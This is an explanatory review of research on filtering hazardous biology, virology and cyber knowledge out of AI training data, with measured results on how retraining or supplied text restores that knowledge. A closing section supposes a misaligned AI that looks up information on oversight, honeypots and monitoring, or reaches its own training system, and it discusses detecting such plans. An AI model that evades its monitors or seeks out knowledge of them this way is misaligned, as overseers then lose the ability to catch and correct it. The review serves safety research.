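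To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues tested models with harmless questions about areas of biology relevant to such threats. In the public version of this test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other AI models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

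The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with the best safeguards that developers can add after training. They did no worse than the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with other safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal activity. This protection quickly wore off even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

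This resistance is modest in absolute terms. The retraining used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such run at about $50 for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting the text may be the bigger obstacle, because the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

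The most serious weakness of filtering was that the models could still read and use the missing information when the researchers supplied it directly. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was in the context window. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the summary.

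O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing missing knowledge with false knowledge, by adding thousands of documents with deliberate errors to the training text. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

### Weaker results at two AI companies

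*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which used a classifier to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. On four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, filtering lowered the model's accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to chance. Assuming the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 12% of the answers without filtering and 8% with it. Its scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

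Choosing which documents to remove was difficult. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on sample documents written by an AI model, and the most accurate was a large model following written instructions. But when they used it to check the choices of a classifier that needed less compute on real training text, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect real web pages differ too much from the AI-written samples.

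OpenAI's results were less favourable. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, the company filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biology, and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not halved. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but the two performed about equally.

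Halving a dataset is a much weaker step than removing a subject, because it leaves most of the coverage. If a fact appears in 40 documents, some of them will almost certainly remain. Wallace and colleagues also compared two separately developed models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained matching models that differed only in their data. OpenAI's result is good evidence that partly removing a subject achieves little, but weak evidence about removing it thoroughly.

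Outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the large companies filter the training data for their main products. Stella Biderman, who helped write *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

Anthropic later decided to rely on classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, rather than on filtering, for chemical and biological weapons, according to Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there. Removing only the most specific information had relatively small effects, and removing enough to matter would probably have taken out so much chemistry and biology that the models became far less useful to scientists. Wei gave no measurements, so it is hard to know how good the filters were, but his account fits the small effect that Chen and colleagues had published.

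### What happens as models grow

In two sets of experiments from 2026, filtering became more effective as models grew. This is evidence against the concern that a filter that works on a small model might fail on a large one, which can learn more from the few documents that slip through.

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping the rest of biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. A gardening article that mentions food poisoning, for example, could keep everything except the words about disease. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

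The largest model, trained with the most thorough form of token filtering, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. Models trained with either method scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, the most closely related subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

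Restoring the removed knowledge took 13 times as much retraining in the largest token-filtered model as in a model that had gone through a leading form of unlearning. It took only 1.5 times as much when whole documents were filtered out, the method O'Brien and colleagues used. How well filtering withstands retraining therefore seems to depend a great deal on the method, and probably on which other safeguard researchers compare it with.

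Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered ones widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works, which it can learn just as well from other text, while a larger model learns more that is specific to the subject, so filtering lowers its performance there more.

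These models are tiny compared with the strongest commercial systems. Frontier models are roughly 700 times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*, if Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of about 5 trillion parameters is right. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a handful of documents that filtering missed or a few examples found with a search tool.

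Dangerous documents that a filter misses are a problem. Developers can catch more of them if they accept losing more harmless text. For example, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of the documents it removed were targets.

Roland and colleagues tested what happens when half the documents are unlabelled. The filtered model predicted text on the subjects meant to be removed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. Their own method, which directs each dangerous subject into a separate part of the network that developers can switch off, reduced that figure to 60%. It also lets a company give the full model to approved users and a restricted one to everyone else without training two models. Some Anthropic researchers worked on the method, but Anthropic says it has not applied the method to any Claude model or tested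 it at frontier scale.

### Evo 2 and other biological models

Evo 2 is an open-weight AI model that predicts DNA much as a language model predicts text. Its developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. As they intended, the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people.

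Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether this gap held up under further training. They compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. A modest amount of further training on viral sequences raised the average from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of a model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Even that model's score was low, so the filter had removed an ability that was weak to begin with.

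The further training also helped with closely related viruses that Wei and colleagues had held back. It helped much less with more distantly related ones, and in one case made no significant difference. A filter therefore gives little protection if it removes one species but keeps its relatives, and more if it removes the whole group.

Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so these tests couldn't show how much the filter had reduced the model's capabilities. Maiwald and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, solved this by training matched pairs of protein models, one filtered and one unfiltered, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the sequences.

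The filtered models did worse than unfiltered models on viral proteins and about as well on almost everything else. The gap again grew with model size. Going from the smallest model to the largest gave models trained without viral proteins 99% of the usual improvement at predicting mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% for viral ones.

Retraining on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost ability. This cost more for larger models, but less than $80 in computing time even for the largest. Most of the relevant sequences are already public, so collecting them would add little to the cost. All these tests measure prediction, and Maiwald and colleagues stress that nobody yet knows how dangerous a given score makes a model.

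### Restricting the data itself

If anyone with the right data can easily undo a filter, the data needs protection too. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a detailed scheme with five "Biosecurity Data Levels" in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*.

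Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers data from which an AI could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Level 2 covers data on how viruses behave in animals, and Level 3 covers data on how they behave in people. Level 4 covers data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones. The restrictions become stricter at each level, and governments would lift them for any disease causing a serious outbreak.

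For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments. Approved scientists send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. England's OpenSAFELY already handles medical records this way. For AI training, the operators would also stop researchers from taking away a model trained on the most hazardous data.

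The scheme applies only to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. This limits what it can achieve, but unpublished laboratory measurements are among the missing information that an AI would find hardest to work out by reasoning. Maiwald and colleagues considered their results encouraging for such controls, because their models needed data from a particular family of viruses to do well on that family and learned little about it from data on other families.

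Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict how fit a virus is from its genetic sequence alone. If these predictions become accurate enough, an AI might not need the restricted measurements, and the levels would need revising. The scheme also vets people, but they may use AI agents to do their analysis. An approved scientist's agent would be working inside the secure environment, so checking what leaves that environment would be as important as vetting the people who use it.

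### Whether the knowledge would stay out

Critics of filtering doubt that it would keep a very capable model ignorant of dangerous methods. People invented every existing weapon without being able to read about it first, so a strong enough reasoner might rederive them from general science. Models can already infer some withheld facts from scattered hints.

Maiwald and colleagues found a limited version of this effect. They gave a filtered model further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. On viral proteins, this closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score on one set of tests and 33% on another. The same training improved the unfiltered model too, so the filtered one stayed behind.

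But inventors also ran experiments, which reasoning alone cannot replace. The objection that a model could rederive filtered knowledge is therefore stronger for designs and calculations than for experimental results.

Searching for filtered knowledge is usually easier than rederiving it. O'Brien and colleagues showed that even a fairly weak model could use a passage it was given, and current systems can find such passages themselves. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien warns that filtering alone won't make open-weight models safe. He thinks aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will stop working as models improve.

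Delaying misuse still has some value because it gives others longer to prepare defences. This is especially true for open-weight models, since a developer cannot take back a model or add a safeguard once people have downloaded it. Filtering the training data also works even when the user is hostile and nobody is monitoring the conversation.

Filtering is much harder to justify for hacking, because hacking ability can grow out of general programming skill, as Claude Mythos Preview showed. A developer who removed enough code from the training data to prevent this would also give up programming, one of the most valuable things a model can do.

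Roland and colleagues suppressed cybersecurity knowledge in their experiments, but their cybersecurity text came from research papers, and the model still learned from a large collection of ordinary code. They showed that the model became worse at predicting those papers, not that it could no longer find a flaw in a program. They accept that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap this much.

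### From misuse to misalignment

All these experiments aimed to keep people from getting dangerous help. In 2023 Shay Ben Moshe proposed using data filtering against misalignment as well. Chen and colleagues have since suggested that developers might remove papers describing effective ways for an AI to deceive people or sabotage their work. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers might also remove information about how they monitor a model's written reasoning, and about honeypots, fake opportunities to misbehave that testers set up to see what a model will do.

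None of these studies tested such a filter, and there are reasons to expect mixed results. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

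If that is right, filtering could keep a model from learning how a certain kind of monitoring works, but it probably wouldn't stop the model from developing aims its developers didn't intend. A model could also learn to deceive from novels, histories and news reports, which no developer would remove.

A model with no knowledge of oversight would also be little help in designing monitoring, and AI systems now do a growing share of AI companies' research, including safety research. A company could keep a second, unfiltered model for that work, as Rathi and Radford suggest for dangerous science, but that model might be the misaligned one.

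Retrieval is also a bigger problem for misalignment than for misuse. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model adds little to what that person could already find. A misaligned AI with internet access would search for itself. Without limits on what it could look up, filtering its training data would only mean that it had to look up the missing information.

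Retraining may be a smaller problem with a misaligned AI than with human misuse. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on whatever they like, but an AI running on a company's computers usually cannot change its own parameters. It would need access to the training system, which it is more likely to have if the company uses the AI to develop other models.

Filtering could make a harmful plan easier to notice even if it didn't make the plan impossible. Rathi and Radford argue that a model without stored knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length in writing, which would give monitoring software much more to detect. A search for the missing facts would leave a record too. These records would help only if the company kept them and someone checked them in time.
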